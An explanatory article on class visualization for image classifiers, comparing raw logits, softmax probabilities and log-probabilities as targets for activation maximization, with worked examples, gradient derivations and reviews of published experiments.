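# Class logits and softmax probabilities as targets for visualizing image classifiers

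## What are class visualizations, logits and softmax probabilities?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the research on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection whose best-known version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the classifier mostly gives the right label. But nobody can tell what the classifier has learned by reading its weights, and a high accuracy score does not show whether it recognizes a cow by its horns or by the meadow behind it.

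A class visualization is an image that a computer has optimized so that a trained classifier responds strongly to one chosen class. People inspect it for the shapes, colours and surroundings that produce the response. The technique is part of feature visualization, which does the same for units anywhere inside a network. A strong response can mean a high logit, which is the raw score the classifier computes for each class, or a high probability, which it computes afterwards. Maximizing the logit can give a different picture from maximizing the probability.

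### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. A neural network passes these values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The next-to-last layer produces a much shorter list, h, whose entries are the image's features. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented the first class visualizations of ImageNet classifiers, using a network in which h had 4,096 entries.

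The last layer turns the features into one score per class:

z_c = w_c·h + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights for class c, one for each feature. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and b_c is a constant. The score z_c is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

An invented classifier has three classes (cow, horse, sheep) and two features, one for horns and hide and one for grass. In one photograph, the features have the values 2 and 1. The cow weights are 1 and 0.5 and the constant is −0.5, so the cow logit is 2×1 + 1×0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The horse and sheep logits are 1 and 0.

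The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. It takes the exponential of each logit, which is always positive, and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials: p_c = exp(z_c) / sum_j exp(z_j).

| Class | Logit z_c | exp(z_c) | Probability p_c | Log-probability log p_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| Horse | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
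| Sheep | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 | |

Each log-probability in the last column is the class's own logit minus the LogSumExp of all the logits, or log p_c = z_c − LogSumExp(z). The LogSumExp is the logarithm of the total, here log 11.107 = 2.408. It behaves like a smooth version of the maximum, always lying a little above the largest logit (here 2), and the gap shrinks as the largest logit increases relative to the others. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_c for the correct class, so the log-probability also links class visualization to training.

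Statisticians use "logit" for a different quantity, log(p/(1 − p)). *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) uses it in that sense, to rank image crops whose probabilities had all saturated near 100%. By that definition, the cow's logit would be 0.687 rather than 2. In work on class visualization, "logit" nearly always means the raw score z_c, as it does from here on.

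The cow logit depends only on the features and the cow's own weights, while the cow probability depends on all three logits. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that a score before the softmax reflects only the evidence for or against its own class, whereas after the softmax a class can lose probability either because the evidence for it has weakened or because another class has become more likely.

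### Activation maximization

Class visualizations are made by activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named and described for deep networks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). The method keeps the network's weights fixed and changes an input step by step to raise the output of a chosen unit. For the cow logit, it works as follows.

1. Choose a starting image, such as random noise or a uniform grey.
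2. Run the image forward through the network and read off the cow logit.
3. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each gives the rate at which the logit would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x_new = x + η·∂z_cow/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the logit no longer rises much or after a set number of rounds.

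Step 3 uses backpropagation, as training does, but adjusts the image instead of the network's weights. The procedure guarantees only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, so different starting images can lead to different results.

Erhan and colleagues applied the method to hidden units rather than classes, in networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the training examples. Some such limit is necessary because a first-layer unit, for example, is a linear function of the pixels, so its response would otherwise grow for as long as the image's norm did. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. This no longer held on patches 20 pixels wide, and they suspected that the method worked at all because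 their images were so simple.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point to very similar methods for early neural networks. In 2012 Le and colleagues used activation maximization to visualize classes in a network trained without labels, so they needed separate annotated images to find out which unit responded to which class. A year later Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier, to their knowledge for the first time. Their network was trained on labelled photographs, so they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class.

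The method has changed little since. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied it to a classifier of microscope images of tissue. They took a large pretrained network with frozen weights, which supplies h, and trained one linear layer on top of it to give the class logits. For each tissue class, they started from a random image and optimized the raw logit for 8,192 steps.

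### Why the image needs a prior

Without added constraints, the algorithm quickly finds an image that produces an enormous response but looks like static to a person. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows a typical example, an optimized image that a network labels "bell pepper" although no pepper is recognizable in it. In the earlier *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), by the same researchers, plain gradient ascent on the softmax output soon passed 99.99% confidence on unrecognizable images. Researchers call these fooling images.

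The static consists mostly of high frequencies, meaning fine patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Researchers only partly understand why these dominate. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attributed part of this to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, because backpropagation through such layers leaves a checkerboard in the gradient. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offered another hypothesis, which they called tentative. In the first layer of their networks, filters for broad patterns had an average activation of 90, while filters for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. If later layers compensate with larger weights on the fine-pattern filters, fine patterns will also be amplified in the gradient, which passes back through those weights.

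Whatever the cause, the remedy is an image prior, which is any penalty, constraint or generative model that keeps the optimized image close to natural images. The simplest version maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the response, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets the penalty's weight. The main kinds of prior differ in how much they assume about natural images.

Pixel penalties discourage extreme values. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted an L2 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image slightly every few steps, which removes fine noise. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) uses a total variation penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which has much the same effect. Both methods also remove some real edges. Another method is to shift the image randomly before each step,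 often with small rotations and changes of scale, so that only patterns that survive the movement can build up. Such jitter gave larger and crisper structures when Mahendran and Vedaldi visualized the "tree frog" unit of an ImageNet network.

Fourier parameterization describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the algorithm adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. With suitable scaling, this makes broad, coherent changes easier to reach than pixel noise, although every image is still possible. Learned generators constrain the image most, because a second network, trained to produce realistic pictures, generates it and the algorithm searches only over that network's inputs.

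Generators give the most lifelike results, but also the hardest to interpret, because a realistic detail may come from the generator and have little to do with the classifier. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) avoided them for that reason in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They first showed that the simpler priors were failing on newer networks. Using the standard Fourier method, they made ten logit visualizations for each ImageNet class on a vision transformer (an architecture that processes an image as a set of patches). These images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs, which they had not seen with older networks. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural images and optimizes only the waves' positions.

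In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that on current networks both MACO and the standard Fourier method still filled the image with repeated fragments. Instead of maximizing a response, they optimized the image so that its activations inside the network had the same distribution as those of real photographs. A class visualization therefore always depends on both the classifier and the prior, and comparing two optimization targets means little unless the prior is the same for both.

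### Why not look at photographs?

A much easier way to get a natural image with a high cow logit is to run the training set through the classifier and keep the photographs that score highest. Erhan and colleagues considered this in 2009 and saw several difficulties. Someone has to decide how many photographs to keep and what they have in common. Often only part of a photograph produces the response, and it is hard to tell by eye which part. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where you can't tell from the picture alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch.

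Optimization can help here because it changes the image only in ways that affect the response. If an object happened to be in the photographs but has no effect on the classifier's response, the gradient does not add it to the image. Olah and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of optimization, because it separates the causes of the classifier's behaviour from things that merely correlate with those causes.

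Yosinski and colleagues found a case where photographs would have misled them. One channel (a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of the nine training patches that activated it most contained flowers. But it also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their webcam, and the optimized images partly showed this.

Here, "cause" means a cause of the classifier's response, which is different from what makes an animal a cow. In the three-class example, grass has a weight of 0.5 in the cow logit. An optimizer would be right to add grass to the image because grass raises that score, even though an animal can be a cow without grass around it.

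Photographs have some advantages over optimized images. They are natural, they show the variety within a class where optimization tends to give one extreme example, and they include cases that activate a unit only moderately. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between the two approaches in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. A finite dataset may contain only weak examples of what a unit responds to, while optimization finds strong examples that may lie far from any natural image. The two approaches work best when each is used to check the other.

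### Three possible targets

Once the algorithm and the prior are set, the remaining choice is whether step 2 uses the logit z_c, the probability p_c or the log-probability log p_c.

Maximizing p_c and maximizing log p_c are closer to each other than to maximizing z_c, which doesn't depend on the other classes' logits. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, an image that maximizes p_c also maximizes log p_c when there is no prior. Their gradients differ, however, which changes the optimizer's path and how far it gets in a limited number of steps. Adding a prior can also change which image is best, because the same penalty is weighed against a differently scaled reward.

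Class visualizations have maximized the logit z_c, the probability p_c and its logarithm, log p_c. Most since 2013 have used the logit, following Simonyan and colleagues, who objected to the probability because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Gustav and colleagues chose the logit because it gave them the most coherent and recognizable images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses it because a high probability does not guarantee a high logit. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* maximized p_c. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the prototype of a class as the image that maximizes log p_c minus an L2 penalty. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also maximizes log p_c, with a text-to-image generator as the prior.

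## Why did class visualizations come to optimize logits?

The preference for logits goes back to one paragraph in a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues. They explained why they did not optimize the softmax probability and reported, in one sentence, that optimizing it had produced worse images. Most later researchers who chose the logit published no comparison.

### The 2013 experiment

Simonyan and colleagues used a single network, a slightly narrower version of AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet classifier of the time. Their network had five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers that ended in 1,000 class scores. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the validation photographs, and the correct class was missing from its top five for 17.7%, both slightly lower error rates than AlexNet's.

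To visualize class c, they searched for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c is their symbol for the logit z_c, and the second term is the L2 penalty. Before training, they had subtracted the average training photograph from every image, so an all-zero image represents that average, and the penalty measures how far I is from it. They started from that all-zero image, followed the gradient to a local maximum, and added the average photograph back to get the picture they published.

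The pictures contained recognizable parts of the classes. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives dog faces, fox ears and cup handles as examples and notes that some parts, such as the fox's ears, recur all over the image. Simonyan and colleagues themselves remarked that a single picture captured different aspects of a class's appearance.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" calls the softmax probability the "class posterior" and objects that an optimizer can raise it for one class by lowering the scores of the others. In the three-class example, an image that lowered the horse and sheep logits would raise the cow probability even if the cow logit stayed at 2. Maximizing the class logit, S_c, keeps the optimizer on the chosen class. The paper also reports that optimizing the posterior gave results that "were not visually prominent", and takes this as confirmation of its objection.

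Simonyan and colleagues gave no evidence beyond that sentence. Their paper includes no images from the posterior runs, no measurements and no list of the classes they tried. They also don't say whether they adjusted λ for those runs, which could matter a great deal because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a logit can go much higher. The starting image has a penalty of zero, so when the target is the probability, any image with a penalty above 1 scores worse than the starting image, however confident the network is. If they kept a λ that suited logits, the optimizer may hardly have moved away from the average photograph it started from, and the images would have been faint for a reason unrelated to rival classes. The poor images are consistent with their explanation, but also with others.

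### Following the probability instead

A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune followed the gradient of the softmax output instead. They wanted to know how confident a network could become about images that people cannot recognize, whereas Simonyan and colleagues had wanted recognizable pictures and had not reported how confidently their network classified them. Nguyen and his co-authors described their experiment as a replication with minor changes, although it replaced the logit with the probability.

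"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" used a ready-made AlexNet with a 42.6% error rate. Each visualization started from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little random noise, and gradient ascent then changed the image until the probability of the target class reached 99.99%. The paper showed images for 20 classes, and most were unrecognizable. Real photographs rarely produce such high probabilities. The network's median confidence was 60.3% on the 50,000 validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

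The researchers then added priors, in three versions:

- With an L2 penalty alone, they shrank the image's difference from the average photograph by 1% at every step. The average confidence was 98.6%, and the images were more recognizable.
- In the next version they shrank it by only 0.1%, but also blurred the image slightly at each step and reset the faintest fifth of the pixels to the average photograph. This tended to give somewhat sparser images.
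- For the last version they took smaller steps and blurred more, which strengthened the prior relative to the target. Many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

The unrecognizable images do not show that the probability is a worse target, because the researchers did not run the same procedure on logits, which also produce noise when the prior is too weak. If anything, the versions with priors count against the 2013 report, because optimizing the probability gave partly recognizable pictures on a similar network with a similar penalty. The two papers may still be compatible, since their settings differed and the researchers in both cases judged recognizability by eye.

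In another experiment in the 2014 paper, the researchers evolved images by random mutation, without gradients, and kept those with the highest softmax output. Images evolved for the dog and cat classes, of which ImageNet has more than a hundred, ended up with low confidence. The researchers offered two explanations. One was that the network had been trained on so many dogs and cats that it was harder to fool about them. The other was that an image can hardly score high as a Japanese spaniel without also scoring high as a Blenheim spaniel, which keeps the softmax output low. Lowering the scores of rival classes may therefore be difficult when the classes are closely related, although Simonyan and colleagues had worried that it was too easy a way to raise a probability.

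### How the logit became the default

By 2016 the same three researchers had switched to logits. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) maximized the units of the last layer before the softmax. They wanted to show the different kinds of image that belong to one class, so they sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and used each average as a starting image. For "bell pepper", the results included a single red pepper on a white background and green peppers on the plant.

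They compared several priors in that work but not the two targets, and they gave no reason for choosing the logit. They noticed that, as a side effect, the network labelled some of the images optimized for "grocery store" more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig". In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues recommended optimizing the probability or its logarithm for anyone who wants an image that raises one class above all others.

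In their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues presented the logit and the probability as two options and wrote that, in their experience, logits gave images of better visual quality. This suggests that they had tried both, but the article does not show the two kinds of image together. The choice was a side issue for them, since they made most of the article's pictures by maximizing channels inside the network. They repeated the 2013 explanation for why probabilities gave worse images, but added that the softmax might simply be harder to optimize through.

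Fel and colleagues credit that article with much of the technique's popularity. The preference for logits also spread to software. The developers of Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, recommend removing a network's softmax before optimizing its class outputs. They give this advice in a parenthesis on a documentation page, also called *Feature Visualization*, and don't explain it. Users who follow it will optimize logits, perhaps without having considered probabilities, and those who target a last layer that includes the softmax may not realize that they are optimizing probabilities.

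In 2023, Fel and colleagues tested MACO, their method for newer networks, against older methods, which they ran with Xplique. They kept the logit as their target and tested how best to constrain the image. They computed their scores from 500 logit visualizations, each for one ImageNet class, on two vision transformers and a ResNet (a deep convolutional network). One score was the share of visualizations that other classifiers assigned to the intended class. Across six such classifiers, it ranged from 48% to 97% for MACO and from 20% to 64% for the standard Fourier method. With suitable constraints, an image optimized only to raise one class's logit often made that class score highest of all 1,000, even in networks that weren't used to make the image.

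They also ran a study with 174 participants. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to predict which copy would activate a class's output unit more. MACO visualizations helped people more than those from the Fourier method, which were not significantly better than no visualizations. All of these tests varied the constraint on the image and kept the same target.

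One of Fel and colleagues' results does bear on the choice of target, because it shows that a higher logit doesn't indicate a better picture. On one of the transformers, full MACO reached a logit of 5.12. When they removed its finishing mask, random crops and added noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. Their FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 211 to 324.5. The Fourier method showed the same pattern, with its logit rising from 3.22 to 12.4 when they removed the random transformations.

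In 2025 Zhu and Cangelosi restated the argument of 2013 by splitting the softmax's denominator in two:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + sum_{j≠c} exp(z_j))

The sum on the right contains only the rival classes, so a probability close to 1 can mean that exp(z_c) is large or merely that this sum is small. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show which of the two happens when an optimizer changes the pixels of an image. Finding out requires running the optimizer on the probability and recording the logits, which Zhu and Cangelosi did not do.

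They used only logits for their class visualizations, in four networks ranging from MobileNet (4.2 million weights) to a vision transformer (86 million). They optimized each image for 1,000 steps, with a Fourier parameterization and random transformations. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red-and-black spotted patterns. MobileNet tended to repeat the same insect many times, while the transformer's images were more abstract and had no clear boundaries.

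They also used the logit to change a network's answer, which is the class with the highest logit. They changed the pixels of a ladybug photograph, too slightly for people to notice, to raise the logit of "monarch butterfly" until it exceeded all the others. The network then classified the photograph as a monarch butterfly.

Two papers from 2026 show that the convention is still in use. Gustav and colleagues chose the logit for their tissue images because of how the results looked, which implies a comparison, but they do not name the alternatives. To measure how recognizable the logit images were, they had four pathologists sort real images and visualizations into nine tissue classes. They then calculated how far the pathologists agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.75 for real images and 0.31 for the visualizations. There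 is no such measurement for probability images, so it is unclear whether they would have scored lower.

*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) also uses the 2013 objective almost unchanged. In federated learning, several participants train models on their own data and share the models but not the data. For each class, the method starts from random noise and searches for the image with the highest logit minus an L2 penalty. Nobody has to look at the image. The height of the logit indicates how much the model has learned about the class, because a model that has seen very few examples of a class should not be able to reach a high logit for it. The paper does not test the probability, but there is a good reason to prefer the logit for this purpose, whatever the images look like. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the 2014 experiments got close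 to 1 for class after class, so the probability would probably separate well-trained classes from poorly trained ones less clearly.

### A measured comparison, on 3D shapes

None of these works shows logit and probability images of the same classes side by side, so the case for logits on photographs rests mostly on visual judgement. *DAM* (Tan, 2024) measured the difference, but on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space.

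The classifier, PointNet, sorted such objects into 40 classes, including airplanes, chairs and cups, with 89.2% accuracy. Tan's prior was a diffusion model, which turned random noise into a realistic shape over 250 small steps. At each step, the gradient of the target nudged the shape towards the chosen class. Tan compared the logit, the probability and the log-probability as targets.

| Target | Shapes classified as intended | Diversity score (higher is better) | Distance from real shapes, FID (lower is better) | Overall score (higher is better) |
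|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 | 4.01 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 | 4.83 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 | 5.68 |

Shapes made by optimizing the logit scored worst on all three quality measures, although the classifier assigned nearly all of them to the intended class. Tan also showed two airplanes for each target. The logit airplanes had more stray points, while the probability airplanes were malformed.

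Tan preferred the log-probability, but its lead is less clear than the overall score suggests. More than a third of its shapes missed their target class. About three quarters of its lead over the probability comes from the diversity score, which rises when the classifier gives different answers for different shapes, so the misses may have raised it. Comparing the logit with the probability is fairer because their success rates were almost equal. The probability's shapes were much closer to real ones on FID, but the two targets were nearly equal on a simpler measure, the distance between individual points (0.055 against 0.054).

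Simonyan and colleagues reported the opposite, but under very different conditions. They had only an L2 penalty to keep their images natural, whereas Tan's generator had learned what real objects look like. Tan also gives a single value for how strongly the gradient guides the shape. If all three targets used that value, the guidance was not equally strong for each, because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, while the gradient of a logit does not. The logit's gradient would then have kept moving points after the probability was already close to 1, which could explain some of the stray points.

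## How can a class probability rise without more of the class in the image?

Simonyan and colleagues objected that an optimizer can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. This can happen with a softmax. For example, if an image gives the target class a logit of 2 and the only two other classes logits of 4 and 1, the target's probability is 0.114. If a second image lowers all three logits, to 0, −2 and −3 respectively, the target's probability rises to 0.844.

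| | Target logit | Rival logits | LogSumExp | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 2 | 4 and 1 | 4.170 | −2.170 | 0.114 |
| Second image | 0 | −2 and −3 | 0.170 | −0.170 | 0.844 |
| Change | −2 | −6 and −4 | −4 | +2 | +0.730 |

The target's logit fell by 2 but the LogSumExp fell by 4, so the log-probability, which is the logit minus the LogSumExp, rose by 2. The probability therefore rose by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the logit fairly measures how much of the class an image contains, the second image contains less of it than the first.

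This shows only what is possible under the softmax. An optimizer cannot set the three logits separately, because they all depend on the same pixels. It changes the pixels along a gradient, which leaves open when that gradient leads to images like the second one.

### The gradient of the log-probability

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. The derivation takes four steps.

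1. Since log p_c = z_c − LogSumExp(z), its gradient is ∇z_c − ∇LogSumExp(z).
2. The LogSumExp is the logarithm of the total T = sum_j exp(z_j). The gradient of log T is the gradient of T divided by T, and each term exp(z_j) contributes exp(z_j)∇z_j. So ∇LogSumExp(z) = sum_j (exp(z_j)/T)∇z_j, and exp(z_j)/T is simply p_j.
3. Putting these together gives ∇log p_c = ∇z_c − sum_j p_j∇z_j.
4. The sum includes the target class, with weight p_c. Taking that term out gives ∇log p_c = (1 − p_c)∇z_c − sum_{j≠c} p_j∇z_j.

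*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) gives the gradients of the logit, the probability and the log-probability. The gradient of p_c is the gradient of log p_c multiplied by p_c, so the two point in the same direction and differ only in length, though this difference in length can still affect the images.

*ECSEL* (2026), which describes a method for learning classifiers as explicit equations, derives the same formula as step 3. It interprets this to mean that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all classes' scores. A feature can therefore raise a class's score and still lower its probability.

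In the formula in step 4, the weight on the target's logit, 1 − p_c, equals the total weight on the other logits because the probabilities sum to 1. The optimizer therefore always gives raising the target's logit as much weight as lowering all the others combined. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that, as a result, if a change in the input raises every logit at the same rate, the weights cancel and the probability does not change.

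Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, write the same direction in a form that is easier to picture. Dividing the formula in step 4 by 1 − p_c gives

∇z_c − sum_{s≠c} α_s∇z_s

where α_s = p_s/(1 − p_c) is rival s's share of the probability that the target does not have. The shares sum to 1. A step that raises the probability is thus a step that raises the logit, minus a weighted average of the steps that would raise the rivals' logits.

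### When the target's own logit falls

The weight on the target logit's gradient is never negative, so if each logit depended on a separate set of pixels, following the gradient of the probability would always raise the target's logit. That logit can fall only because the logits of different classes depend on some of the same pixels.

In the example at the start, suppose that each unit of a fur pattern adds 1 to the target's logit, 3 to the stronger rival's and 2 to the weaker rival's. Removing two units of fur then produces exactly the change in the table. At the first image, the average effect of a unit of fur on the three logits, weighted by the class probabilities, is 0.114×1 + 0.844×3 + 0.042×2 = 2.73. Fur adds only 1 to the target's logit, which is less than this average, so the gradient of the target's probability points toward less fur. The optimizer therefore removes fur, even though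 fur is evidence for the target.

For any number of pixels, a small step of size η along Wang and Wang's direction changes the target's logit by about

η(‖∇z_c‖² − sum_{s≠c} α_s∇z_s·∇z_c)

The first term is the squared length of the target's gradient, and the dot products in the second measure how much the rivals' gradients overlap with it. With no overlap, the target logit rises as it would if the objective excluded the rivals, and with some overlap it rises more slowly. It falls only if the average overlap exceeds the first term, which requires rivals whose gradients are longer than the target's and point in much the same direction.

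*Feature Visualization* goes further than the 2013 paper and says that making the alternatives unlikely is "often" the easiest way to raise a probability. The weights alone do not support this, since the target's weight equals the rivals' combined weight. If suppression is easier, the rivals' logits must respond more strongly than the target's to changes in the pixels. There is some evidence that the logits of strong rivals do. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, computed logit gradients for 145 classes on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and found that the gradients tended to be longer for classes with higher logits. They expected a dominant class's gradient to count for three to four times as much as the others. If the same holds for the images produced during optimization, it would usually be easier to lower a dominant rival's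 logit than to raise a weak target's, at least at first.

### The direction in the last hidden layer

The competition between classes takes a simple form in the features h, the output of the last hidden layer. Each logit is w_c·h + b_c, so its gradient with respect to h is the list of weights w_c. The formula in step 3 becomes

w_c − sum_j p_j w_j

The direction in this layer is w_c for every image when the target is the logit, but it changes during the run as the probabilities change when the target is the log-probability. Wang and Wang point out that all classes share the earlier layers. The other classes therefore enter the calculation only in this layer, and backpropagation carries a single combined direction back to the pixels, which takes no more computation than for one logit.

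*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the same direction for targeted adversarial attacks, which alter an image so that a classifier gives a wrong answer the attacker chose. Reducing the cross-entropy loss moves the features towards the target class's weights and away from those of the other classes. This effect fades as the other classes' probabilities approach zero.

The earlier classifier of cows, horses and sheep had two features, one for horns and hide, with the value 2, and one for grass, with the value 1. Only the cow's weights mattered before. Suppose now that the horse and sheep have the weights below and constants of zero, which give the same logits as before, 1 for the horse and 0 for the sheep.

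| | Horns and hide | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Horse weights | 0 | 1 |
| Sheep weights | −0.5 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 0.620 | 0.667 |
| Cow weights minus average | 0.380 | −0.167 |

An optimizer that maximizes the cow logit adds horns and hide, and also grass. One that maximizes the cow's log-probability adds horns and hide but removes grass, because grass raises the horse and sheep logits more than the cow logit. Removing all the grass and changing nothing else would lower the cow logit from 2 to 1.5 but raise the cow's probability from 0.665 to 0.766.

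In this case the cow logit still rises along the gradient, because the added horns and hide outweigh the lost grass. Removing the grass also doesn't make the image any less a picture of a cow. A lower logit means the image contains less of what the classifier counts towards the class, which may include things that aren't part of the animal.

### Many weak rivals or one strong rival

How much the rivals affect the image depends on how the probability is spread among them. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives all 1,000 classes the same logit, so each has a probability of 0.001. The weights in the gradient are then +0.999 on the target and −0.001 on each of the 999 rivals. The rivals' weights still sum to −0.999, but if their gradients point in many different directions, those gradients largely cancel, and the optimizer changes the image almost as it would when maximizing the logit.

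Now suppose that one rival has a probability of 0.98 and the target has 0.01. The weights are +0.99 on the target and −0.98 on that rival, and the other 998 classes share the remaining −0.01. The optimizer therefore gives removing the rival's features nearly as much weight as adding the target's. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the extreme case. Multiplying all the logits by an ever larger factor shifts nearly all the probability to the class with the highest logit. The weights then approach +1 on the target, −1 on that class, and 0 on the rest.

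Two experiments on photographs agree with this. Wang and Wang changed ImageNet validation photographs very slightly to favour the correct class, using nine convolutional networks and four directions:

- the gradient of the target's logit;
- that gradient minus the plain average of the rivals' gradients;
- that gradient minus the strongest rival's gradient;
- that gradient minus the rivals' average weighted by their shares, which is the direction of the probability.

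Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer versions of the weights, allowing no pixel value to change by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. They confirmed the main result, that subtracting the strongest rival or the weighted average raised the target's probability and the networks' accuracy, whereas the logit gradient, alone or minus the plain average, raised the target's logit. Subtracting a plain average over hundreds of rivals therefore had little effect, unlike subtracting a single strong rival.

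The other experiment used heat maps made with GradCAM, a common method that marks the regions of a photograph that count for or against a class. Eriksson and colleagues computed maps for both the logit and the probability in a classifier of 200 bird species. With each map, they kept the regions that counted for the top class and blurred the rest. On photographs where the second class had a probability above 0.1, the top class's share of the two classes' combined probability rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the logit map and to 0.858 with the probability map. On photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, the share after blurring was 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map.

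The near tie on the easier photographs is partly a ceiling effect, since the top class started at 0.985 and could hardly rise. When the researchers kept the regions that counted against the top class, its probability fell to 0.442 with the logit map and 0.351 with the probability map. That difference is smaller than on the contested photographs, where the probabilities were 0.428 and 0.271. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the contributions of rival classes with small probabilities cancel. They saw a similar pattern with another kind of heat map, applied to a vision transformer that classified food. The logit and probability maps differed clearly on a photograph that could have been pad thai or rice, but the two maps were much alike on a photograph with one dominant class and many others at around 0.05.

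These experiments started from photographs, whereas a class visualization starts from noise or plain grey. A visualization can begin with many weakly competing classes and gain a strong competitor later, for example when patterns that raise the target's logit also raise the logit of a similar class. The influence of the competing classes can therefore change a great deal within one run.

### How weak rivals add up

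The gradients of weak rivals cancel only if the classes respond to different things. ImageNet has a block of 130 dog and cat classes, and many of these presumably respond to fur, eyes and muzzles. Suppose again that all 1,000 logits are equal, and that every class's gradient has length 1. If the gradients of these 130 classes point in unrelated directions, their combined contribution has a length of about 0.001×√130, or 0.011. If they all point in the same direction, it is 0.13, more than eleven times as long. An optimizer making a teapot would then remove fur 13% as strongly as it adds teapot features, although each dog or cat class has a weight of only 0.001.

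The effect is larger when the target is itself a dog breed. Suppose an image looks like a dog but no particular breed, so that the 130 dog classes share nearly all the probability, about 0.0077 each. The target's weight is +0.992 and the others' weights sum to −0.992. If a feature, such as fur, raises all 130 logits equally, its contributions cancel. More fur then no longer raises the target's probability, although an optimizer that follows the logit would keep adding it. Only changes that distinguish the target breed from the others still raise the probability.

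In an example from Wang and Wang, a classifier assigned a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for the northern fulmar, another seabird, and 0.221 for the albatross. They made a GradCAM map of the albatross logit and blurred the regions that counted against it, but the albatross's probability fell to 0.013 instead of rising. Most of the bird's features counted for both species, and more for the fulmar, so the regions that supported the albatross were not necessarily the ones that distinguished it from the fulmar. When the researchers used a map of the albatross's probability instead, blurring raised that probability to 0.835.

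Similar rivals also make a high probability harder to reach. To reach 99% against a single rival, a target needs a logit 4.6 higher than the rival's. Against 129 rivals with equal logits, its logit must be 9.5 higher than theirs. The image then has to be selective, raising the target's logit above every rival's rather than just raising it.

### The dog and cat classes

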